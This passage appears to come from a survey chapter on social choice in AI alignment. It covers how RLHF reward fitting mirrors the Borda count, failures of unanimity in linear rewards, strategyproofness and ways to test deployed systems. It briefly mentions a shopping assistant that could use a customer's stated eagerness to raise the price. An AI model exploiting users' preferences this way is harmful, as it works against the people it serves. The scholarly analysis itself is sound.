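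Whoever sets the tolerance, the weights or the exponent can therefore decide the outcome. In the European data weighted by population, Lera-Leri and colleagues find that permissiveness ranks first at $p = 2$, where the preference for religiosity is 0.495, and religiosity ranks first at $p = 3$, where it is 0.521. They advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with $p$ before choosing an exponent. The plot helps decision-makers understand the data, and can show that the same exponent gives a consensus closer to the median for one table and closer to the midpoint for the other. But it also lets an official who wants a particular result pick the exponent that produces it.

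Fixing all these settings before anyone sees the data would remove that temptation, but someone would still have to choose them. When the choice binds everyone, an elected council has a better claim to make it than the software's developer, because residents can vote the council out. The separate agreements would still help the council by showing which groups a single policy would overrule and on which values.

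## Aggregation inside language models trained on human comparisons

Developers who train language models on human feedback also combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a rule for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer pools these labels and uses them to fit a *reward model*, which scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

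Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one correct judgement. If the raters want different things, fitting the reward model determines how much each preference counts. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out more generally that the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, can act as a voting rule even when its designers intend it to be neutral.

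The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the labels that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used for pairs of paths. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ as

$$\sigma(r(y) - r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most likely.

The raters compare answers, not states of the world. They see an answer but not what its reader will do with it, so advice that helps one reader and harms another gets a single score unless the prompt reveals who is asking. People affected by an answer have no say unless they rate it. Each label records an overall preference, so the developer can't tell whether a rater chose an answer for its honesty or its politeness. In the table about Anna, Ben and the park cameras, RLHF estimates something like the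 bottom right-hand entry without estimating the others.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, a small change to $r(y)$ must leave the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

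The right-hand side is the average number of answers that a rater ranks below $y$, which is $y$'s Borda score per rater. If we add ½ to both sides to include the comparison of $y$ with itself, the left-hand side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same increasing function for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and credit Anderson and colleagues (2009) with the result about rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in work on "hidden context". Hidden context is information that affects people's labels but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

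Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their town should put cameras in its park. Answer A recommends the cameras, B sets out both sides, and C declines to answer. Sixty percent of the raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
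| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that 58% prefer B to A.

This result may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over polarising ones, and that critics say it favours bland ones. A developer might prefer widely acceptable answers or polarising ones, but many have never considered the choice.

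The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, after this stage it gives B about 1.4 times as often as A when $\beta = 1$, and about 21 times as often when $\beta = 10$.

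Before the fit, many developers replace the shares for each pair with the majority's choice and treat the minority's choices as noise. This can reverse the ranking, because the fit then ranks answers by how many pairwise majorities they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

### Which answers the raters compare

The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. If the developer draws both answers in a pair independently from a generator, the Borda score of $y$ becomes the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a random draw. In the example, A scores 0.1 more than B against a draw of A or B (a draw of the same answer counts as a tie), but 0.4 less against a draw of C. If refusals make up a share $c$ of the draws, A's lead over B is

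$$0.1(1-c) - 0.4c = 0.1 - 0.5c.$$

Therefore, even with the same rater preferences, A ranks first if fewer than 20% of the sampled answers are refusals, and B ranks first if more are.

Language models easily produce many versions of one answer, such as refusals that differ only in their wording. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that adding such near-duplicates can substantially change the rewards in the standard fit. They also proved that this can be prevented by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer, so that near-duplicates split a weight between them. Someone still has to choose how to measure distance. If the measure places two refusals with different reasons close together, they count as one answer, even if the reasons matter to the raters.

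### Strengths of preference that the labels hide

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 0.1, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 0.5. B's average utility is then higher by 0.14. If the strengths were swapped, A's would be higher by 0.26. In both cases, raters who always pick the answer they prefer produce the same labels. Noisy labels carry some information about strength, but Halpern and colleagues explain that the pooled share of labels for each answer still can't reliably identify the one with the highest average utility, unless the probability of preferring an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility, which it doesn't in the Bradley-Terry model.

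If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Two studies in the survey prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under mild conditions on the structure of preferences. To use the second comparison this way, the developer has to record which labels came from the same person.

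Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no reward. It looks for a policy whose answers at least half of raters, on average, would prefer to those of any other policy. For a single prompt, the result is a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected pairwise majority margin. If one answer beats all the others, as A does here, the lottery always picks it. In a cycle, it chooses at random among several answers. For the eleven residents whose majorities formed a cycle, it would choose cameras with probability 7/11, no surveillance with 3/11, and lighting, the Borda winner, with 1/11.

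Gölz and colleagues proved a guarantee for this approach. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a rule achieves, and take the largest value of this ratio across all preferences that could have produced the labels. Let $\eta$ measure how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. For large $\eta$, the worst-case ratio is at most about $\eta/2$ for Nash learning, and no rule can guarantee a lower ratio with one comparison per rater. Always giving the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry reward has a worst-case ratio of at least about $\eta$. These results cover only the worst case, so either method could do better on typical prompts.

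### Rewards that are linear in an answer's features

So far, each answer has had its own score. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes the score from features of the answer. In the simplest case,

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta_1 x_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d x_d(y),$$

where the $x_j(y)$ are $d$ numbers that describe the answer, often taken from inside a language model, and training sets the weights $\theta_j$.

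The features a linear reward uses limit which rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature, so it cannot produce the other four of the six rankings.

Ge and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that requiring the reward to be linear in an answer's features can break unanimity. For a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, there are cases where every voter prefers one answer but the best-fitting linear reward scores another higher, even though each voter's own preferences are linear in the same features. This can't happen when each answer has its own score, because the answers are then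 ranked by Borda count, which respects unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* using a single voter and a limit on the size of the weights. For example, suppose the voter gives the two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and the fitted weights must form a vector of length 1.

| Answer | Features | Voter's score | Fitted score |
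|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter ranks a first, then c, then b. The fitted weights, about 1 and 0.06, reverse b and c. Answer a is far from the other two, so putting almost all the weight on the first feature makes the model much more confident about two of the three comparisons. Answers b and c are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

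Disagreements among voters limit the weights in a similar way. If some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss penalises a large gap between the two scores in either direction. Training then uses the limited weights to fit the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which may not include those on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that many raters are unlikely to agree completely. They therefore treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters, much as we treated Anna's values earlier. A violation then means that an answer can get a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic.

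More flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three voters. It can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and limited weights. They also show that linear rewards satisfy unanimity, under some further assumptions, if comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and the compared answers are always the same distance apart. Even then, linear rewards can go against a consistent set of majority preferences. Real answers are unlikely to be spread so evenly, though a developer could select or reweight comparisons to come closer.

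### Imposing unanimity and majority preferences

Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, which doesn't minimise a loss. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining answers in order of how many pairwise majorities they win, and takes the first one that some linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The result respects unanimity, and it follows the majority on every pair whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking that some linear reward can produce. (Nasipuri and colleagues report that the proof of Ge and colleagues' result about loss functions contains an incorrect value of $\theta$, but that correcting it saves the result.)

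The rule gets stuck at the first position if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each voter's ranking is linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and measure how far the reward must depart from a linear one. They add a separate correction, or slack, to each answer's score:

$$r(y) = r_\theta(y) + \varepsilon_y.$$

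A linear program finds the weights and corrections that minimize the total correction $\sum_y |\varepsilon_y|$ while ensuring that every unanimous and majority preference holds by at least a chosen margin. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough majority preferences to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a solution always exists. In the worst case, the total correction grows with the square of the number of answers.

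The corrections cannot be applied to new answers, because each belongs to an answer in the data. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by the required margin, and the developer deploys only that part. Nasipuri and colleagues tested this approach on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic under discussion. They sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and represented each statement by 768 features.

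| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The method removes about 92% of the reversals. Nasipuri and colleagues describe the improvement as a 16.12% reduction, which is the difference in percentage points.

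The standard fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure occurs with real rankings, though not often. Reversals of ordinary majorities were ten times as common. Some of these may not come from the linear form, since the Borda count itself can overrule a majority. Unlike the Bradley-Terry fit, the new programs also target the quantity in the table. The percentages measure agreement with the observed preferences, and a developer would also need to know how well each reward ranks statements on new questions.

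### Impact space

An overall ranking doesn't show who gains and who loses from a model's behaviour. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this by assuming that each person's utility is linear in the features of an option. They summarise a model that chooses between pairs of options by its *impact*:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big],$$

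where $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the two options in query $z$, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model chooses the first. Suppose one patient would gain 10 more years of life from a kidney than another but has waited 2 years less. A model that chooses this patient with probability 0.9 has an impact of $0.4 \times (10, -2) = (4, -0.8)$ on that query, compared with tossing a coin. Someone who gives a year of life a weight of 1 and a year of waiting a weight of 2 values this at $4 - 1.6 = 2.4$.

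Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of the entries of $\psi$, and the possible impacts form a convex set. Finding the model with the greatest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, even if the model must also guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF has the same impact as following the choice of a randomly picked rater for each query, if the queries in training match those in use. This follows from the same equation as the Borda result. In the chatbot example, the fitted model chooses B over A 58% of the time and a random rater does so 40% of the time, but B's expected wins against A and C add up to 1.4 in both cases. Their result applies to a model that chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, not to one that always gives the answer with the highest reward.

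If raters always label the option they prefer and everyone labels the same share of each query, pooled RLHF is equivalent to picking one person at random and doing what that person wants, so nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. If the labels are noisy and stronger preferences produce more consistent labels, people can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues also call the noiseless version "unanimous", meaning only that it gives people what they want if all their preferences are identical. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' result, which concerns people who agree about one pair of answers but disagree about others.

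Drawing a person at random can waste almost all the achievable welfare, for example if a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. To see how much it wastes in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each person's choices in four datasets:

- **Kidney allocation:** respondents chose between two patients described by five features, about 400 times each.
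- **Language model answers:** 2,387 annotators from five countries compared answers at least 20 times each. The analysis reduced each answer to 15 features.
- **Food distribution:** 19 people with a stake in a food-rescue charity each made 45 choices between possible recipients, described by seven features.
- **Trolley problems:** participants in the Moral Machine experiment chose which of two groups to save, from 20 types of character. The analysis kept people with 100 to 500 responses.

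| | Welfare lost by drawing a person at random | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the fitted weights on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is relative to the greatest possible total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who favour each option. The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. The first column also estimates the loss from pooled RLHF with noiseless, equally shared labels, because it has the same impact as the random draw. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predict people's choices only slightly better than chance.

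In the language model data, some people do worse than they would if the model chose at random, whether the developer maximises total welfare, uses pooled RLHF or draws a person at random. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevents this but lowers the average, mostly because of a few people whose minimum is hard to meet. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that setting such minimums is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of welfare with extra weight on exactly those people.

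All these figures come from calculations on recorded choices, and nobody trained a language model with the new rules. Adding up welfare also requires a common unit. In a Bradley-Terry fit, people who choose more consistently get larger weights, so they count for more in the sum unless someone rescales the weights. In three of the four datasets, "welfare" mostly measures how well a decision matches the respondents' views about what should happen to others. A minimum level of welfare in the kidney data therefore protects respondents from decisions they disagree with, but guarantees nothing to the patients.

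## Properties to require of an aggregation method

Arrow's conditions apply to a group's ranking, but a system that acts for people also needs guarantees about its decisions and about how it treats those who report their preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding whole AI systems to such standards. No method meets all of these requirements, so a designer has to know which failure each one prevents and which failures a particular system can tolerate.

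### Treating participants properly

*Unanimity over final decisions* means that if everyone prefers one available outcome to another, the system does not bring about the second. Checking each intermediate step is not enough to ensure this. When weights and degrees were averaged separately, the resulting consensus was against a change that Anna and Ben both scored at 0.62. Rules that start from each person's overall scores or rankings usually have this property, but a linear reward model fitted to the same people's comparisons can lack it.

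*Equal treatment* means that the result stays the same if two people swap reports. It stops a system from favouring its developer's friends or its earliest users. Any rule without personal weights has this property. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system that ignores everybody has it too, and they doubt that equal treatment is always desirable, since a decision may affect some people far more than others.

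*Responsiveness* rules out systems that ignore people or react perversely to them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines it for rules that choose by lottery: if someone moves an option up their ranking and changes nothing else, that option's probability must not fall. Adding up scores and the Borda count both satisfy this, but maximal lotteries do not. For the eleven residents whose majorities formed a cycle, the maximal lottery chose cameras with probability 7/11. Suppose two more residents join with exactly opposite rankings, which leaves the majority margins unchanged. One of them ranks lighting first and cameras second. If that resident moves cameras to first place, the probability of cameras falls to 7/13, because lighting now loses to cameras by a wider margin and this shifts probability to no surveillance, the plan that beats cameras.

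*No penalty for taking part* means that nobody gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Anna and Ben's separate consensus also lacks this property. If only Ben reports, the group's score for the change is 0.62, and the system makes the change. If Anna also reports, the score falls to −0.1, and the system rejects a change she wanted. Bachmann and colleagues add that an AI system may use people's stated preferences against them to pursue its own objective. For example, a shopping assistant that learns how badly a customer wants a product could show them a higher price.

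### Stable answers and copied reports

*Stability* means that small changes in the reports have only small effects on the result. It matters because reports are unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the labels used to train language models often represent no real preference, and suggests judging the strength of the signal by how consistent a person's attitude is. A designer could ask people the same questions twice and check whether the decision changes.

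The mean is stable, since one person among 101 can move it by at most 2/101 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the median can jump. If 51 people score a plan at 0.8 and 50 score it at −0.8, and one of the 51 switches to −0.8, the median falls from 0.8 to −0.8 while the mean falls by only 0.016. Even with a stable score, a yes-or-no decision can flip when the score is near the threshold. A system can avoid repeated reversals by requiring a clear lead before it changes course, but this favours whatever is already in place.

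An aggregation method should give a *unique answer*, so that arbitrary details of a computer program don't settle a dispute, as they did when the European survey data left the order of religiosity and permissiveness undetermined. But no rule can always name one winner while treating all people equally and all options equally. If Anna prefers $x$ to $y$ and Ben prefers $y$ to $x$, swapping the people has the same effect as swapping the options, so neither option can win. The system therefore needs a published tie-breaking rule or a lottery. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique except in special cases involving ties.

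*Resistance to duplicated options* prevents whoever writes the list of options from changing the result by adding copies. Rules that score each option separately meet this requirement, but the Borda count does not. Under maximal lotteries, exact copies don't affect the result, but near-copies can.

*Resistance to duplicated agents* is much rarer. If three people report 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, and the third opens two more accounts that each report −1, the median falls from 0.2 to −0.3. Copies don't affect the worst-off rule, which depends only on the lowest score, but a single fake account with a very low score can determine its result. In practice, a system has to verify that each participant is a different person.

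### Minorities, computation and reasons

*Protection of minorities* can mean a guaranteed minimum for each person, as in the calculations by Wojtowicz and colleagues, or a guaranteed share of influence. Bachmann and colleagues describe the second idea as proportionality, meaning that a group with a given share of the people should be able to influence at least that share of the decisions. Suppose that every year 30% of residents want one park project and the other 70% want another. Over ten years, the minority would get none of its projects under majority rule and about three under proportionality.

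Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest using the consensus with exponent $p=\infty$ when minorities need special care, as in funding wheelchair ramps. If 95 people score ramps at 0 and five score them at 1, the median ($p=1$) is 0 and the midpoint ($p=\infty$) is 0.5. But if the five score them at −1 out of hostility, the midpoint is −0.5. In another version of the paper, they recommend $p=1$ when a small faction only wants to sabotage the process. The designer therefore has to judge which outliers deserve protection before choosing the exponent.

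*Feasible computation* matters because a system that cannot finish the calculation must use an approximation, which may lack the properties of the exact rule. Of the rules covered so far, Kemeny's is most clearly hard to compute. For a fixed list of options, a maximal lottery can be found by linear programming, and the mean, median and Borda winners are easy to compute. A language model, however, has far too many possible answers to apply any rule to all of them.

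*Reasons that can be explained* let people find mistakes and appeal decisions. People can check "at least half of you rated this plan 0.2 or higher" more easily than a reward model's score, which comes from thousands of learned weights. Value-by-value methods give the most detailed reasons, but they may violate unanimity.

### Misreporting

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If a rule lacks this property, people who understand the rule can gain at the expense of those who answer honestly.

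The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Lighting beat cameras by 13 points to 12 among the eleven residents. If one of the five who rank cameras first pretends to prefer no surveillance to lighting, lighting drops to 12 points and ties with cameras, which win if the system breaks ties alphabetically. An and Du report that annotators can have the same incentive to misreport their preferences when a developer pools their labels into a reward model. One defence they list is to use rules that always choose an option that beats every other by majority, if there is one.

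Such rules may be harder to manipulate, but they are not strategyproof. Return to Anna, Ben and Clara, whose preferences form a cycle. A rule that names one plan has to leave somebody with their last choice:

- If it picks cameras, Ben can pretend that no surveillance is his favourite. No surveillance then beats both other plans by two votes to one, and he gets his second choice.
- If it picks lighting, Clara can do the same by ranking cameras first.
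- If it picks no surveillance, Anna can do the same by ranking lighting first.

Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that the problem is general. The **Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem** applies to rules that accept every combination of rankings, always pick exactly one option and allow at least three different options to win. Any such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks one particular person's favourite. The theorem does not show how often people can gain by lying, or whether they know enough about others' reports to do so.

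*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to show how much welfare can be lost by making RLHF strategyproof. With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. One example is a method that picks a labeler at random and uses their favourite answer. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite, but the random draw gives a total welfare of 1, while the compromise would give 9.9, and everyone would prefer it to the draw.

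Ignoring the problem can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can make one existing method, which maximises estimated total welfare, perform almost arbitrarily badly by claiming a strong preference about something nobody cares about. For example, suppose nine labelers give detail a weight of 0.1, one gives it −0.1, and none of them cares about emojis. Using the average weights, a detailed answer without emojis scores 0.08 and a brief answer with an emoji scores 0. If the labeler who dislikes detail claims to give emojis a weight of 1, the average weight for emojis becomes 0.1 and the brief answer wins.

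Another way to discourage dishonest voting is to limit each question to two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a system can hold a separate vote on every query it will face, counting only which option each person prefers. Voters then gain nothing by exaggerating, and a false vote can only help the option they like less. This requires each person's benefits to add up across queries, so that the answer to one does not change what they want from another.

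Voting on each decision separately can still violate unanimity over the whole set of decisions. Suppose three residents vote on three proposals, each worth 3 to a different resident and −1 to the other two. A majority rejects every proposal, although adopting all three would leave each resident better off by 1.

### When the median protects a group

Suppose three agents have true scores of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, and each wants the group's score to be as close as possible to their own. If all three report truthfully, the mean is 0.1 and the median is 0.2. If the third agent reports −1 instead, the mean falls to −0.13, which is closer to −0.3, but the median remains 0.2, so exaggerating gains the agent nothing under the median.

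Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a general principle that explains the difference. A strategyproof method in effect gives each person their favourite result from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. Under the median, the third agent's menu runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and an honest report of −0.3 gets the closest result, 0.2. Under the mean, the menu runs from −0.13 to 0.53, but the same report gets 0.1 instead of the closest result, −0.13.

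This protection covers one number at a time, such as a speed limit or a budget, and holds only if each person likes a result less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. It fails when a decision depends on several medians, such as when a town adopts a change if the median for security plus the median for privacy is positive.

| | Security | Privacy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
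| Ben | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Clara | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.4 | |

The medians sum to 0.1, so the town adopts a change that Clara opposes. If she falsely reports −1 on security, the security median drops to 0.1, the total becomes −0.3, and the town rejects the change. Taking the median of each person's overall sum would have given −0.1 with honest reports.

The median also stops protecting against exaggerated grades when a system chooses the option with the highest median. When the three residents graded the park plans, lighting won with a median of "good". Clara had graded lighting "bad" and cameras "acceptable". If she grades cameras "excellent" instead, their median rises to "excellent" and they beat lighting, her last choice.

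Kleine Buening and colleagues apply medians to RLHF by estimating each labeler's weights separately, taking the median of each weight across labelers, and choosing a policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. They prove this method is approximately strategyproof. Their upper bound on what a labeler can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound.

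The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each weight is positive or negative, so a lie about one feature cannot affect another. Real answers often violate this assumption. For example, adding warnings to an answer also makes it longer. The paper also proves that the policy approaches the greatest total welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons increase. This can be true only if the median and mean weights lead to nearly the same policy, because total welfare depends on the mean. If a minority cares much more than the majority, the median and mean can differ widely.

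### Judging a consensus by its decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose *minimal decision divergence*, a principle that measures the distance between two value systems by how much their decisions differ. In a participatory budget, where residents decide how to spend public money, each resident's value system implies a set of projects to fund. The method looks for a consensus whose set is as similar as possible to the residents' sets.

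This is better than comparing tables of weights, because a small difference in weights can reverse a decision. Suppose Anna weights two values equally and scores a change at 0.6 on the first and −0.5 on the second. Her overall score is 0.05, so she favours the change. Consensus weights of 0.45 and 0.55 give −0.005, which means rejecting it. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are much further from hers but give 0.49, which leads to the same decision as hers. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say they implement the principle by limiting how far a group's tables may differ from each member's, but this example shows that such limits do not guarantee similar decisions.

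The principle has limits. If we count the yes-or-no decisions that differ, and for every possible pattern of decisions some value system produces it, the best consensus follows the majority on each question, so it would reject all three proposals that residents would rather adopt together. The result also depends on which decisions are on the list and how often similar ones appear. Abia and colleagues note that the calculation grows with the number of decisions, so a large system would have to approximate the result from a sample.

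Sierra and colleagues raise a very different possibility among their questions for future work. They ask which way of combining people's preferences would maximise the alignment score of a given set of norms:

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f \in F} \mathrm{Algn}^{G}_{N,V}(f).$$

Here $F$ is a set of candidate aggregation functions, which the paper leaves unspecified. If $F$ includes a function that returns 1 for every change, that function is selected, because it gives every set of norms the highest possible score. Under this function, the group counts as strongly preferring both a change and its reversal.

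Excluding such functions does not solve the problem. Suppose $F$ contains only weighted averages, and three agents' alignment scores for a tax are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The highest average puts all the weight on the first agent, so the search produces a dictatorship of the most satisfied person. Requiring equal treatment does not prevent the search from favouring functions that ignore low scores, since a function that always returns the highest individual score treats agents equally and still gives a higher result than the mean or the median. Sierra and colleagues avoid this problem when they ask which norms have the best alignment, because they keep the aggregation function fixed. A designer should choose the function first, for reasons that do not depend on how well the system's norms will score.

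### Testing whole systems

Bachmann and colleagues treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, $f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y$, which maps a request $X$ and the stated preferences $P_i$ of $n$ stakeholders to an output $Y$. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants to be featured prominently.

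The tests treat the system as a black box. To test whether taking part harms a stakeholder, we can run the system with and without their preferences and check which output they prefer. (The paper describes this comparison correctly in words but reverses it in its formula.) Repeating this for many requests and stakeholders gives a compliance rate. Testing unanimity against every possible output is impossible, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the output with the one the system gives when it ignores all stakeholders. If everyone prefers the output that ignores them, consulting them has made the result worse.

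When a system behaves randomly and is too complex for proofs, it makes sense to measure how closely it satisfies a property. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) similarly replaces pass-or-fail versions of unanimity and independence with graded measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a population split 60 to 40 to compare a standard reward fit with a rule by Ge and colleagues that enforces unanimity. The rule respected unanimity in every run, with 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, but the simulation did not show that its top-ranked answer was better than the standard fit's.

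Some requirements are impossible to meet in full. Bachmann and colleagues' version of the majority criterion forbids an output if a majority prefers another possible one. When majority preferences form a cycle, this forbids every output in the cycle, so even a perfect system would fail. Even if 300 independent tests find no violation of a requirement, the true violation rate could still be about 1%.

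The tests also require knowing which output each stakeholder prefers. Bachmann and colleagues expect software to infer this from simpler statements, so an error in that software could hide a violation or report one that didn't occur. They have not yet tested real systems with their framework. They also propose tracking outcomes over time, because a university may have no cause for complaint if the chatbot omits it once, but does if the chatbot omits it repeatedly even though it offers suitable courses.

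### Rules against properties

The table assumes that each rule chooses from at least three options and gives nobody extra weight. The first four rules need scores that are comparable in the ways described earlier. "Unanimity" refers to the option finally chosen. The entries for lotteries assume that people judge lotteries by expected utility. All entries follow from the definitions or from standard results in voting theory.

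| Rule | Unanimity | Responsive | Safe to take part | Ignores copied options | Ignores copied agents | Safe to be honest | Protects minorities | Reason it can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | If they feel strongly | Greatest total benefit |
| Highest median | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | At least half rate it this highly |
| Worst-off rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The lowest score is as high as possible |
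| Nash product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | From losses | Best balance of proportional gains |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | High average rank |
| Kemeny's rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Fits the most pairwise preferences |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | No | No | Exact copies | No | No | No | No other lottery beats it on average |
| Random person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In proportion | Everyone had an equal chance |
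| Separate averages of weights and degrees | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Scores well on shared values |

### Which properties matter most

For a public service, such as the software that decides about the park, equal treatment and clear reasons should come first, because residents cannot easily leave and need a way to challenge decisions. The rule will be public, so organised groups will look for ways to exploit it. To limit this, the town should verify identities and use medians for single quantities such as a budget. For choices between several plans, it could accept some risk of manipulation in return for a rule that finds compromises.

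A household assistant serves a few people who know each other and make many small decisions together. Duplicate accounts are a minor concern, and strict equality may be wrong, since a teenager should have more say over her own bedroom than her brother does. It matters more that nobody ends up worse off for telling the assistant what they want, and that the same person does not lose every time. Strategyproofness is worth little here if it means ignoring how strongly people feel. If a child always claims to care enormously about dinner, letting family members take turns choosing is easier than using a formally strategyproof method.

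A system serving many countries should prioritize protecting minorities and resisting manipulation, because governments can create accounts or coordinate reports on a large scale. It also has to decide whether to treat countries or people equally. Counting countries equally gives a citizen of a country of one million a hundred times the influence of a citizen of a country of 100 million, while counting people equally lets a few large countries outvote the rest. Strengths of preference are hard to compare across languages and cultures, which is a reason to avoid adding them up. The system should let countries differ wherever one country's choice does not bind another, set common rules only where it must, and guarantee a minimum for people whose own government does not represent them.
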